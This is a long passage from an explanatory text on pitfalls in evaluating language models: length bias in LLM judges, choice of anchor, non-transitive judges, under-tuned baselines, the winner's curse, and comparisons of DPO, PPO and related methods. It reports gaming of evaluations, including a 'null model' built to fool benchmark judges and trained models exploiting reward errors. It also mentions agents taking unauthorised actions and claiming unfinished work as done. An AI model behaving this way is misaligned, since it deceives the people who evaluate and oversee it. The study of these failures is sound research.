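Dubois and colleagues measured how much a model could gain from being asked for more detail. GPT-4 Turbo won 22.9% of comparisons against its own ordinary answers when told to be concise, and 64.3% when asked for as much detail as possible. Claude 2.1, a much weaker model on this benchmark, scored 24.4% when asked for detail, which was higher than GPT-4 Turbo's score when told to be concise.

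To correct for this, they fitted a formula to the judge's past decisions:

$$P(\text{judge prefers the model})=\sigma(\text{model term}+\text{length term}+\text{prompt term})$$

The model term is the model's general advantage over the anchor. The length term depends on how much longer the model's answer is than the anchor's, with diminishing returns. The prompt term accounts for some prompts being harder for the anchor than others. Setting the length term to zero estimates how often the model would have won if both answers had been equally long. On this measure, GPT-4 Turbo's score varied only between 41.9% and 51.6%.

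The correction overturned some rankings. On the March 2024 leaderboard, a version of the open model Mistral that used DPO and best-of-16 sampling had a raw win rate of 34.9%, ahead of Claude 3 Opus at 29.0%, but its answers were nearly twice as long. After the correction, the Mistral model scored 30.0% and Claude 3 Opus 40.4%. The Mistral model fell eight places, as did another trained with KTO, a different preference method, while an older version of GPT-4 that wrote short answers rose 20. A reader of the raw table might have concluded that preference training had lifted an open model above a leading commercial one. Dubois and colleagues say the changes are consistent with open models having exploited the length bias, though the developers may not have intended this.

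Across 38 models, length control raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98, though the improvement fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07). But longer answers can also be more informative. Hu, Song and colleagues, in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, divide the win rate into a part that does not depend on length, such as correctness, and a part that reflects how much information the answer contains. They found that length affects the verdict through the second part. If a longer answer wins because it includes something the user needed, length control takes away credit the model earned.

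People's votes had a similar problem. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (August 2024), Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang adjusted the Bradley-Terry fit for differences between the two answers in length and in the number of headers, lists and bold passages. After this adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. Length had by far the largest effect. Li and colleagues caution that they only analysed existing votes. If a model works through a problem step by step, its answer may be both longer and more accurate, and the method can't separate the effects of the two on its success.

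Whether to control for style depends on what the ranking is for. A company that wants to know which chatbot its customers will enjoy should probably not control for it. Someone who wants to know which training method makes a model more truthful should, and should probably not rely on casual votes at all.

*Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, October 2024) describes a more extreme failure. It tested a "null model" that gave the same irrelevant output to every prompt. Human judges would have given this model zero, but it achieved a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0, where the best verified model had 57.5%. Length control had raised its win rate from 76.9%, because the output was short. On Arena-Hard-Auto, a similar benchmark with harder prompts, it scored 83.0, against 82.6 for the best verified model.

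Zheng and colleagues designed this output to deceive the judge, so the result doesn't show that ordinary entries were in the wrong order. It does show that useless answers can get a very high win rate. This matters most when developers train a model against the same kind of judge that later evaluates it, because training can exploit the judge's errors, as in the medicine example.

Developers can also tune models to please human voters. In April 2025, the operators of Arena announced that Meta's Llama 4 Maverick entry had been "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). They said Meta should have made this clearer, and they added the publicly released version to the leaderboard and changed their policies. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reported further problems with the leaderboard, including undisclosed private testing and selective reporting of scores.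 Selective reporting inflates scores even when every vote is honest. If a developer privately tests ten equally good variants and publishes only the best result, that result will be about 1.5 standard errors too high on average.

### How two anchors can give opposite rankings

The choice of anchor can change a ranking even if the judge is perfect. Suppose a benchmark has 60 coding prompts and 40 writing prompts, and the judge always picks the answer of higher quality:

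| Model | Quality of code | Quality of writing | Win rate against X | Win rate against Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 4 | 60% | 60% |
| B | 6 | 6 | 40% | 100% |
| Anchor X | 7 | 5 | | |
| Anchor Y | 5 | 5 | | |

Model A ranks above model B when both are compared with anchor X, but below B when the anchor is Y. Only A writes good enough code to beat X on the coding prompts. Both models beat Y on those prompts, so A gets no credit for being much better at coding, and its poor writing puts it behind B. In a direct comparison, A would beat B 60% of the time.

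The three labellers in the dieting example produced a cycle of preferences only as a group, but a single language model judge can produce one by itself, which makes its judgements non-transitive.

In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) used 20 models and the AlpacaEval prompts to look for cycles, in which a judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. They showed the judge each pair of answers in both orders and averaged the results. When GPT-4 Turbo was the judge, about 4% of prompts produced a cycle among three models of clearly different ability, and 8.5% did among three similar models. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker judge, produced cycles on 21% to 23% of prompts, however far apart the models were in ability.

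Part of the cause was position bias, a tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears. Swapping the order of the answers changed at least one of GPT-3.5 Turbo's three verdicts on over 96% of prompts. GPT-4 Turbo was much steadier, but it produced some cycles even on prompts where swapping made no difference. Asking the judge to reason step by step reduced position bias but increased the number of cycles.

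Most of this inconsistency averaged out over the whole benchmark, and no three models formed a cycle in their overall win rates. Smaller inconsistencies remained. GPT-4 Turbo tied with GPT-4o, and GPT-4o won 68% of its comparisons with Claude 3 Opus. GPT-4 Turbo should therefore also have won 68% of its comparisons with Claude 3 Opus, but it won 72%.

Changing the anchor model changed the rankings. Xu, Ruis and colleagues used each of the 20 models in turn as the anchor, which gave 20 rankings. Only 20% of the models had the same rank in all of them, and an average of 61% kept their place between any two rankings. The 20% figure exaggerates the instability, because a model counts as having moved even if it swaps places only once with a near-equal neighbour. But many papers claim a similarly small lead over a rival, and in this test such a lead could depend on the anchor.

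### Why the best and worst models make poor anchors

Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*. They had five judges each compare every pair of 22 models on all 750 prompts of Arena-Hard v2.0, for a total of over 850,000 comparisons. They could then compare the ranking each anchor would have given with the ranking from all pairs.

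With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the best anchor was the mid-ranked Gemma 3 27B. Ranking the models against it put about 5 of the 231 pairs in a different order from the full comparison. The worst anchor was o3, the strongest model, with about 21 pairs in a different order, and weak anchors also did badly.

The anchor model, o3, beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts. When two models both lose to the anchor, or both beat it, the judge's verdicts don't show which of the two is better. If a share p of the models beats the anchor on a prompt, the chance that two randomly chosen models get different results is about 2p(1 − p). This is 50% if half the models beat the anchor and about 10% if one in twenty does.

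Don-Yehiya and colleagues call a prompt informative for two models if their verdicts against the anchor differ. Their judges could also distinguish clear wins from slight ones, so the share of informative results could exceed 50%. It was 61% for the best anchor by this measure, o3 Mini, and 45% for o3. They then calculated how many prompts a benchmark needs for an 80% chance of showing that one model is better than another:

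| Share of informative prompts won by the better model | Informative prompts needed | Total prompts, best anchor | Total prompts, o3 as anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 617 | 1,012 | 1,372 |
| 60% | 153 | 251 | 341 |
| 65% | 67 | 110 | 149 |

The benchmark's 750 prompts are too few to detect a 55% advantage reliably with any of these anchors. Taking the size of each win into account helps, but the test would still need about 930 prompts with an average anchor. These percentages also describe the judge's verdicts, so if the judge makes random errors, the real advantage has to be larger than 55% to show up as 55%.

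An anchor works best when it is about as capable as the models under test, so benchmark maintainers have to replace it as models improve. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that ten prompts were usually enough to spot the least informative anchors.

They also advise against using an anchor where it isn't needed, and their advice applies to much research on alignment methods. If a paper proposes a variant of DPO, the obvious test is to compare it directly with DPO. With three models, comparing every pair takes no more judgements than comparing each model with an outside anchor.

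### All-pairs comparison and panels of judges

If researchers can afford it, they can compare every pair of models and fit Bradley-Terry scores to the results. Xu, Ruis and colleagues tested how far this brought the AlpacaEval ranking into line with Arena's:

| | One anchor | All pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Without length control | 0.814 | 0.854 |
| With length control | 0.950 | 0.964 |

The figures are rank correlations, where 1 means an identical order. Length control helped far more than removing the anchor. However, the test somewhat favoured length control, because the Arena ranking used as the reference had also been adjusted for style.

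The obvious drawback of all-pairs comparison is the number of matches it requires. Adding one model to a list of 100 takes about 100 new matches, each over the full set of prompts. Xu, Ruis and colleagues cut this to about seven, with almost the same accuracy, by matching the new model with opponents near its estimated level, much as chess tournaments do.

Another drawback is that the ranking now depends on which models are on the list, so the order of two models can change even though neither model has. In the coding and writing example, A wins 60% against each of the other three models. B wins 40% against A, 40% against X and 100% against Y, which also averages 60%, so A and B tie in the Bradley-Terry fit if every pair is compared equally often. Adding another weak model like Y puts B ahead, while adding another good coder like X puts A ahead.

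Comparing all pairs does not make the judge any better, either. In the experiment by Don-Yehiya and colleagues, the all-pairs rankings put only about 67% to 76% of model pairs in the same order as Arena's human voters, depending on the judge. For every judge, the best of the 22 anchors matched the human ranking more closely than the full comparison did. This is probably partly luck, since the best of 22 attempts is likely to look good. Nobody could have picked that anchor without already knowing the human ranking. People also disagree with one another, so even a perfect judge might not match the votes exactly.

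Using several judges can help if they make different mistakes. If three judges are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority verdict is right 78% of the time. If they all make the same errors, the majority is right only 70% of the time, and their agreement makes the verdict look more reliable than it is.

In one reassuring early check, Dubois and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large judge the same five models, and all three ranked them in the same order. Mistral Large's own win rate rose from 32.7% with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge to 45.5% when it judged itself, but it still ranked third.

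*Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (Song, Zheng and Xu, 2026) tested whether judges that agree on how to rank models also agree on individual answers. Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 scored the answers of 32 models to 100 writing tasks. Their rankings of the models were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.99, but the correlation on individual answers was only 0.72. The rankings agreed more closely because averaging over 100 tasks cancels out many errors and because the models ranged from barely coherent to very good. The lower correlation matters more for training on a judge's scores, since that depends on individual answers.

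One task was to write an investor pitch for a Chinese education company. The answer projected large profits from after-school tutoring, and the judges praised its confident, professional presentation. All of them missed that China had banned this kind of for-profit tutoring in 2021. Song and colleagues then had each judge list the relevant background knowledge and write its own criteria before scoring. Claude lowered its score from 9.3 to 6.5, GPT-5.1 gave 3.7, and Gemini still gave 9.9.

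In a further test on two models' answers, the correlation between judges that wrote their own criteria was only about 0.24. Giving them the same five headings, such as "style" and "structure", raised the correlation to about 0.62, even though each judge still decided what the headings meant. Song and colleagues conclude that about 62% of the agreement came from the shared format.

They interpret this as evidence that judges often agree because they reward the same surface features. The tutoring example supports that, but agreement could also have dropped because judges that write their own criteria are partly measuring different things. They would then agree less even if their original verdicts had been sound. Song and colleagues had no human ratings, so they could not say which scores were more accurate. At the least, when judges have all used the same scoring sheet, their agreement is weak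 evidence that they are right.

### Where the benchmarks stand in 2026

Researchers still use AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, but Arena has changed a good deal. Arena announced that it now gives each model a range of possible ranks alongside a single rank, based on the uncertainty in all the models' scores. The range makes it easier to see when a lead is too small to mean much, but it accounts only for chance variation in the votes, not for biases the voters share.

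Arena has kept finding new biases. In May 2026 it began counting votes from comparisons shown in the middle of ordinary chats. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, these voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model they had just been talking to. Arena added both effects to its Bradley-Terry fit. A correction that works for one leaderboard does not always suit another. In August 2025 Arena stopped applying its usual style control to the search leaderboard by default, because style affected those votes differently.

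Since July 2026, Arena has also ranked models without waiting for people to vote on them. Its *Product Changelog* describes AutoEvals, which score answers with reward models based on millions of past votes and take hours instead of days. However, the reward models may have learned the voters' biases, and they could be least reliable when a model's answers are unlike any that people have voted on.

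A small lead on a benchmark may not help anyone choose between the strongest models. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex came out in the same week of February 2026, and Lambert observes in *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation* that the tiny gaps between their headline scores did not show which one to use. The differences became clear only when people used the models, especially on long tasks.

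Arena now measures some of those differences directly. Its Alignment Index, introduced in October 2026, tracks specific failures in real sessions with AI agents, such as taking unauthorised actions and claiming to have finished work they did not finish. This is closer to what alignment researchers want to know than a vote on which answer someone liked. But each failure has to be defined, and definitions can also produce a false ranking. Another of Arena's agent scores measured how quickly a model recovered after a failed command, so a model whose commands never failed got no credit for that. In the same month, Arena changed this score to count failures per command and had a language model decide what counted as a failure, and many models changed places.

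## Weak and under-tuned baselines

Even with an accurate judge and a suitable anchor, an unfair comparison can let a method win without being better. Researchers usually know their own method best and have more reason to work on it, so they tune it more. They may also use an old version of the rival method, give the rival a worse prompt, or copy its score from a paper with a different setup.

Optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a model's weights during training, are a well-documented example. Most developers of language models use one called AdamW, and the inventors of alternatives have often claimed to train models 1.4 to 2 times as fast. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall et al., 2025) found that several of them had taken their AdamW baseline from the training recipe for GPT-3. Changing only the learning rate (the size of each training step) in that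 recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast on a small model. After careful tuning of all eleven optimisers in the study, none was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. For the largest models tested, with 1.2 billion parameters, the advantage fell to about 1.1 times.

Giving every method the same settings can still leave some of them under-tuned. Wen and colleagues found that the optimiser AdamW worked best with a weight decay (a steady pull of the weights towards zero) of about 0.1, while Lion, a similar optimiser, needed about 0.6. Any shared value would have been worse than optimal for at least one of the two.

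Tuning can also change which method comes first. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (Omi, Bae et al., 2026) compared algorithms that learn to play games or control robots from recorded data. With the original code and published settings, the algorithm BCQ came out ahead of another, IQL, across 49 datasets. After both were tuned, IQL was ahead.

### What extra runs are worth

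Suppose researchers try n settings at random and report the best score. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, gave a formula for the score they should expect. The best of n scores is at most v only if all n scores are at most v, which has probability $P(V\le v)^n$. The expected best score is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[V_n^*]=\sum_v v\,\left[P(V\le v)^n-P(V<v)^n\right]$$

where V is the score of a single run and the bracket is the probability that the best score is exactly v.

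Now take two identical methods whose scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 2. The researchers run the baseline once and their own method n times:

| Runs of their own method | Expected best score | Chance of beating the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0 | 50% |
| 5 | 72.3 | 83% |
| 20 | 73.7 | 95% |
| 100 | 75.0 | 99% |

If a method gets 20 runs and its baseline gets one, the method will appear to lead by about 3.7 points on average, even if it is no better. With n runs, its chance of winning is n/(n + 1), as it was for best-of-n sampling. The first few runs matter most, so giving the baseline 10 runs instead of one would shrink the expected gap to about 0.7 points.

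Giving each method the same number of runs can still favour one of them. Suppose method A's scores have a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 2, while method B's have a mean of 68 and a standard deviation of 4. A has the higher expected best score with up to three runs each, and B with four or more. Dodge and colleagues found this pattern when classifying the sentiment of film reviews. Logistic regression, a simple statistical method, did better with fewer than 10 runs, and a neural network did better with more. The best scores alone don't show how the comparison depends on the number of runs, so Dodge and colleagues recommend plotting the expected best score against the number of runs.

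Researchers can draw this curve from existing runs by replacing the probabilities in the formula with the shares of recorded scores. Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that this estimate is too low on average. If the recorded scores are 68, 70 and 72, it gives 70.9 for the best of two runs, because it allows the same run to count twice. Averaging the best score over the three possible pairs of different runs gives 71.3, and Tang and colleagues showed that this version is unbiased. In one of their simulations with 25 recorded runs, the original estimate ranked two neural networks in the wrong order once n reached 20.

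Both versions assume that researchers chose their settings at random. Many choose them by hand and use each result to decide what to try next, and the formula doesn't cover that.

### The winner's curse

Whether the method would still score 73.7 on new questions depends on why the scores varied across its 20 runs. If the settings caused all the variation, the winning run will average 73.7 on new questions too, though the comparison is still unfair to the baseline, which might have done equally well with 20 runs. If luck with the test questions caused all the variation, the winning run will average only 70. If each cause accounts for half of the variance, it will average about 71.9.

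This tendency of the highest of several noisy scores to be too high is known as the winner's curse. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, studied it in systems that search automatically for a good prompt. If developers pick the winning prompt by its score on a set of benchmark questions and then report that same score, it will probably overstate how well the system does on new questions. Zhang and colleagues proposed a correction called SIREN:

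1. Run the search on one set of questions and keep a fixed shortlist of prompts.
2. Take a separate set of questions and split it at random into two halves.
3. Score the prompts on the first half and give higher-scoring prompts more weight.
4. Work out the weighted average of the prompts' scores on the second half.
5. Repeat this with new splits, average the results, and estimate the uncertainty by randomly reweighting the questions.

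In tests with eleven open models on mathematics and law questions, reporting the top score gave results 1.0 to 3.1 points above the reference value on average, depending on the subject and the search method. For mathematics with random search, the top score correctly showed whether the tuned system beat the default prompt in only 21 of 44 cases, while SIREN did so in 42.

These figures probably overstate the winner's curse, because the reference value uses SIREN's own weighting, which is nearly even. A prompt with 40% accuracy gets only about 5% more weight than one with 35%. The reference is therefore close to the average of the whole shortlist, whereas most developers would use the best prompt. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that part of the gap comes from this difference.

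Another of their baselines, which allows a better estimate, picks the single best prompt on one half of the questions, scores it on the other half, and averages over ten splits. The top score was 0.7 to 0.9 points higher than this average. That gap is much smaller than 3.1 points but could still reverse a close result.

SIREN's guarantee applies to a fixed shortlist, so it does not cover how much the result would change if developers reran the search. Developers with plenty of questions can avoid much of this problem by choosing the prompt on one set of questions and reporting its score on another.

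### Audits of published comparisons

#### Reinforcement learning for language models

In 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely shared papers that used reinforcement learning to improve language models' reasoning. Some had startling results, such as large gains from random rewards. Each paper's baseline was the model before training, and Chandak and colleagues found that most of the papers reported baseline scores well below official or standardised figures. In quite a few cases, the trained model's score was also below those figures.

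One of the papers, *Spurious Rewards*, reported that random rewards raised a model's score on a mathematics test by 21.4 points, from about 49% to about 70%. The same model had scored 64.3% in a standardised evaluation before any training, which would make the gain only about six points. Chandak and colleagues suggested that unsuitable prompts, sampling settings or length limits, or a failure to recognise correct answers, could have lowered the starting scores.

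Chandak and colleagues only compared published figures, though, and did not re-run any models. A better evaluation might have raised the trained model's score as well as the baseline's. If it had added 15 points to both, the gain would have been as large as the paper reported. Some of the official figures came from prompts that included worked examples. Chandak and colleagues concede that this is not entirely fair, but argue that training should at least beat such an easy improvement. The audit is good evidence that the papers had not established their gains, but it doesn't show that the gains were false.

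Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, checked some similar comparisons by scoring the same answers in two ways. The answers came from released models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics. The first method used programs copied from public code, most of which look for the answer in a special box. The second used a program that also accepts answers in ordinary text, such as "The correct answer is B". On multiple-choice tests outside mathematics, the average gain across four pairs of models was 22.5 points with the public programs and 4.0 with Lyu's program. About 82% of the apparent gain came from the models learning to put their answers in the box.

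Lyu wrote his own prompts and applied some of the programs to tests they were not written for, so he did not reproduce any published score. A larger pair of models, trained with a different recipe, kept almost all of the gain. On free-form mathematics problems, both the original and the trained models nearly always used the box, so format made little difference. His result therefore shows that the problem Chandak and colleagues suspected can be large, but not whether they were right about *Spurious Rewards*.

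A baseline can also have fewer attempts at each question. If a model has a 30% chance of solving each problem, it will solve 94% of them at least once in eight independent attempts. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) criticises papers that allow a trained model many attempts and the original model only one or five, and reports that several prominent gaps between the two models shrink or disappear under matched conditions.

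#### Machine learning for differential equations

The most thorough of these audits comes from outside AI safety. Engineers use partial differential equations to describe things like the flow of air over a wing, and they usually solve them with standard numerical methods. Many researchers have claimed that machine learning solves them faster. In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) searched for every paper that compared the two on equations related to fluids. They found 82, of which 76 claimed that machine learning outperformed the standard methods.

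They judged each of the 76 papers by two rules. The first was to compare methods at equal accuracy or equal running time, because a standard method can also run much faster at lower accuracy. The second was to compare against an efficient standard method for the equation in question. By their assessment, 60 papers (79%) broke at least one rule.

McGreivy and Hakim reached this verdict on most papers by reading them and judging their baselines. They repeated the comparison with a stronger baseline for only ten papers, and the standard method won in seven. In one case, machine learning went from a claimed 12 times as fast to 35 to 500 times slower. In another, machine learning still won, but its advantage fell from about 1,000 times to 7 times.

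The ten papers were not a random sample, so the result does not show that 70% of the field's claims are false. McGreivy and Hakim mostly chose highly cited papers on simple problems. More generally, choosing a strong baseline can take expert knowledge. Someone who knows machine learning well may not know which numerical method is best for a given equation, and an alignment researcher may have the same difficulty with a rival technique from another field.

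#### Language models and graphs

Podstawski (2026), in *Big Claims, Small Margins*, looked at methods that use language models to classify items in a network, such as scientific papers linked by citations. He took 24 tasks from three recent studies and ran four baselines that need little compute on the same data, with 50 tuning runs for each search. For the methods based on language models, he used the highest average score that each study had reported instead of re-running them.

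One of the low-compute baselines classifies each item by its words and then adjusts the result using the item's neighbours. It trailed the best published score by a median of 2.3 percentage points, and on 15 of the 24 tasks it came within three points of that score or beat it. But the published score was significantly higher on 12 of the 22 tasks where Podstawski could run a statistical test, and significantly lower on only one. So most of the compute-intensive methods' advantages were small, but many were probably real.

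The comparison was also somewhat hard on the baseline, because Podstawski compared this one fixed method with the best of several others. He did not re-run those other methods, so he could not tell how they would have performed under his own procedure.

His reading of the papers and their code shows why copying baseline scores is risky. One paper's table contained 32 baseline scores identical to those in an earlier paper, and he found no statement that they came from there. Two papers using the same data split reported scores of 94.2% and 81.8% for the same method, probably because other parts of the setup differed. A researcher who copied the lower score could report a gain of more than ten points without improving on the method.

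### What counts as fair tuning

The obvious remedy is to tune every method equally, but equal tuning is hard to define. Choi, Shallue and colleagues argued in *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning* (2019) that even settings with the same name are not always comparable, because they can have different effects or units. Researchers also rely on their experience with each method to choose which range of values to search, and the effort that went into gaining that experience is hard to measure.

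Choi and colleagues found that tuning choices could reverse published rankings of optimisers. Earlier studies had reported that Adam, the predecessor of AdamW, did worse than simpler optimisers. Those studies had tuned the learning rate but left some of Adam's other settings at their defaults. When Choi and colleagues tuned all the settings, Adam never did worse than the simpler optimisers.

They had a theoretical reason to expect this. Adam can imitate one of the simpler methods arbitrarily closely if one of its settings is large enough, so with unlimited tuning it cannot perform worse than that method. The same reasoning applies to many alignment methods. If a new variant adds a term to an existing method's objective, setting that term's weight to zero recovers the original. A variant that scores worse than the original on the measure used for tuning has therefore not been tuned enough,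 and one that scores slightly better may have benefited only from having an extra setting to adjust.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* proposes giving every algorithm "a comparable opportunity to perform well", which need not mean identical settings. There are at least three ways to make this more precise.

#### Equal runs

Giving each method the same number of runs is easy to do and to check, but it favours methods with fewer settings to tune, such as DPO, over methods with more, such as PPO. If one method has two settings with five plausible values each, 25 runs cover every combination. If another has six such settings, there are 15,625 combinations, and 25 runs cover only 0.16% of them.

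More runs reduce this problem, though perhaps slowly. Omi and colleagues gave each algorithm about 200 runs on most datasets. On tasks such as robot control, most of the improvement came within the first 25 to 50 runs, but the ranking of the algorithms took longer to settle. They found that scores varied more between settings than between random seeds in 92% of cases. Running a baseline ten times with the same poor settings therefore gives a precise estimate of how it performs with those settings, but doesn't show how well it could perform with better ones.

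#### Equal compute

Runs of different methods can take very different amounts of computing time, so it may be fairer to give each method the same total. This shows which method a developer should use with a given amount of computing time, and the best method can change with that amount. Dodge and colleagues compared three ways of representing text for a classifier. The simplest was best with less than two hours of computing. Features from a fixed language model were best with between about six hours and a day, and adjusting the language model itself was best with ten days.

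Researchers need to measure the time each method actually used. *Winning by Peeking* (2026) describes a comparison of automated machine-learning systems that all had the same nominal time limit. Two systems treated it as a strict limit, but the researchers' own system checked it only before starting another round of its search, so it could run over.

#### Best effort by each method's advocates

Researchers can also let a method's advocates tune it themselves under common rules, which uses their knowledge instead of trying to equalise it. AlgoPerf, a public benchmark for training algorithms, works roughly this way. Entrants submit an algorithm, and the organisers measure how long it takes to reach a target score on several tasks using the same hardware. In one track, entrants specify a range of settings to search, and the best run on each task counts. In the other, the algorithm must use a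 single configuration for every task, and any tuning it does counts towards its time.

Results can differ considerably between the two tracks. According to *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (2025), five entries beat a tuned baseline in the first track of the original competition, but only the winner was competitive with the baseline in the second. Rankings also depend on the target. In a later round, the optimiser Muon rose from sixth place to first when Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues made the targets 12% easier (*Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms*, 2026).

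Carefully tuned comparisons can still disagree. Wen and colleagues found Muon faster than an optimiser called Mars, while another large study published at about the same time found the opposite. Wen and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to batch size, the amount of data used in each training step. The other study used smaller batches in its most thoroughly tuned experiments, which favours methods like Mars that average out noise. Both rankings may therefore be correct under the conditions each study tested.

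Best effort is probably the best standard for claiming that one method is better than another, while equal compute suits advice to developers on a fixed budget. But best effort requires someone to work hard on the baseline, and an old method may have no one left who wants to do that. In the later AlgoPerf round, the entry that came second out of 13 was nominally a newer optimiser, but its settings made it effectively a very well-tuned AdamW.

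## The rankings of DPO, PPO and their variants, 2023 to 2026

Between 2023 and 2026, DPO, PPO, REINFORCE, GRPO and SimPO each came first in at least one comparison of methods for training language models on preferences. These comparisons usually also differed in tuning, training data, model size or the way researchers scored answers, and these differences explain much of the disagreement between the rankings.

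### From DPO to PPO and REINFORCE

DPO appeared in 2023 and soon produced many of the best results on academic benchmarks, even though OpenAI and Anthropic had used PPO for ChatGPT and Claude. Xu and colleagues, whose counterexample to DPO appeared earlier, asked in 2024 whether researchers could get much better results from PPO. They trained a 34-billion-parameter version of Code Llama on programming problems, starting from a standard version of PPO and adding one change at a time:

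| Method | Introductory problems solved within five attempts |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 38.6% |
| PPO with batches of 64 | 18.0% |
| + advantage normalisation | 38.1% |
| + larger batches | 42.3% |
| + moving reference model | 44.4% |
| Iterative DPO | 34.2% |

PPO updates the model according to each reply's advantage, which is how much better it scored than expected. Advantage normalisation puts these values on a common scale within each batch. A moving reference model slowly follows the model being trained, so the KL penalty doesn't tie the trained model to its starting point. Iterative DPO repeats DPO on fresh replies from the current model.

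On code, iterative DPO would have beaten the first version of PPO by 16 points, but it lost to the last version by 10. On dialogue, the same three changes to PPO raised its score only from 0.706 to 0.718, and even the first version scored higher than DPO (0.611) and iterative DPO (0.678). Poor tuning of PPO can therefore explain a reversal on code but not on dialogue.

On a harder set of programming problems in these tests, the model trained with DPO scored 0%, down from 15.2% before training, and wrote meaningless fragments of code. This collapse may have come from a failed training run rather than a limit of the method.

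In a safety test by Xu and colleagues, DPO's replies were safe 55.4% of the time and PPO's 99.5%. DPO's rate rose to 95.8% when they first fine-tuned the model on safe replies and removed pairs in which both replies had the same safety label. It reached 99.9% after several rounds of training on new replies. Better data closed the safety gap, but DPO's replies were still less helpful than PPO's.

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) measured the effects of data and algorithm separately. They trained a 13-billion-parameter model with each method on each of five preference datasets and averaged its scores on 11 benchmarks. PPO scored higher on every dataset, but by only 0.7 points on average. Switching from the worst dataset to the best raised the score by 6.3 points with either method. DPO on the best dataset scored higher than PPO on any of the other four.

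Ivison and colleagues found that PPO led DPO by 2.3 points on safety, but the entire lead came from training on one dataset, votes from Chatbot Arena. Training on those votes lowered the model's safety score from 91.8 to 79.4 with PPO and to 67.3 with DPO. Across the other four datasets, PPO was slightly behind DPO on safety.

Also in 2024, Ahmadian and colleagues argued for REINFORCE, a much older algorithm that raises the probability of high-scoring replies more directly. PPO adds a second model that predicts rewards and a limit on how far each update can change the policy. *RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025) says that Ahmadian and colleagues found that REINFORCE and a variant of it beat PPO under certain conditions, but explored a somewhat limited range of settings.

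### Seventeen algorithms and 3,500 runs

Spangher and colleagues, most of them at Google Research, compared 17 algorithms in over 3,500 training runs, aiming to give each an equal chance. For each algorithm, they tried 27 combinations of three learning rates, three weights for the KL penalty and three values of a setting specific to that algorithm. They chose the settings after consulting the methods' inventors.

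The model was a version of Google's Gemma with 2 billion parameters. It learned either to summarise Reddit posts or to give helpful and harmless replies. For the final comparison, a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model judged each trained model's replies to 200 prompts against those of the model before RLHF. These are some of the win rates:

| Algorithm | Summaries | Helpful and harmless replies |
|---|---|---|
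| GRPO | 75% | 68% |
| REINFORCE with baseline | 69% | 69% |
| DPO (online) | 69% | 69% |
| IPO | 69% | 51% |
| Best-of-n cloning | 68% | 58% |
| REINFORCE | 64% | 67% |
| PPO | 58% | 59% |

GRPO generates several replies to each prompt and compares each reply's reward with the group's average. REINFORCE with baseline subtracts an estimate of the expected reward from each reply's reward. IPO is a variant of DPO that aims for a fixed gap between the preferred and rejected replies instead of an ever larger one. Best-of-n cloning trains the model to imitate the best of two to eight replies, which differs from drawing n replies each time someone asks a question.

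Spangher and colleagues named IPO, DPO, REINFORCE, GRPO and best-of-n as the consistent leaders, but that description fits GRPO, DPO and REINFORCE better than IPO and best-of-n. On helpfulness and harmlessness, IPO hardly beat the model it started from, and best-of-n cloning finished a point behind PPO.

With 200 prompts, two win rates of around 65% must differ by about nine points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. GRPO's 17-point lead over PPO on summaries is well above that threshold, but its 6-point lead over DPO is below it. DPO's leads of 10 and 11 points over PPO are only just above it, and with 136 possible pairs among the 17 algorithms, a few gaps of that size could arise by chance.

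The judge also makes errors. Spangher and colleagues put its accuracy at 70%. If its errors were random, even a model that always gave the better reply would win only about 70% of comparisons, and DPO's 69% would mean that it was really better on about 98% of prompts, which is hard to believe. These replies may have been easier to judge than those used to measure the judge's accuracy. Or the judge may have shared some errors with the reward model used in training, which was also a Gemma model, and the algorithms may have learned to exploit them. Some of the trained models did learn odd behavior. One answered a request for a summary by repeating the fragment "increa" dozens of times, and Spangher and colleagues warn that collapses of this kind sometimes earned artificially high rewards.

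At least three differences could explain why PPO did so much worse here than in the tests by Xu and colleagues:

- The setting specific to PPO in this study was the sampling temperature, which controls how varied the replies are. The search did not include batch size, which had mattered a great deal on code.
- DPO was an online version that collected new preferences during training. Xu and colleagues had also found that fresh replies improved DPO on dialogue and safety.
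- The model had 2 billion parameters instead of 7 to 34 billion.

Nobody has tested these explanations one at a time. Most of the algorithms also did best at the lowest learning rate tested, so a lower one might have improved them and changed their ranking.

### Twenty variants of DPO

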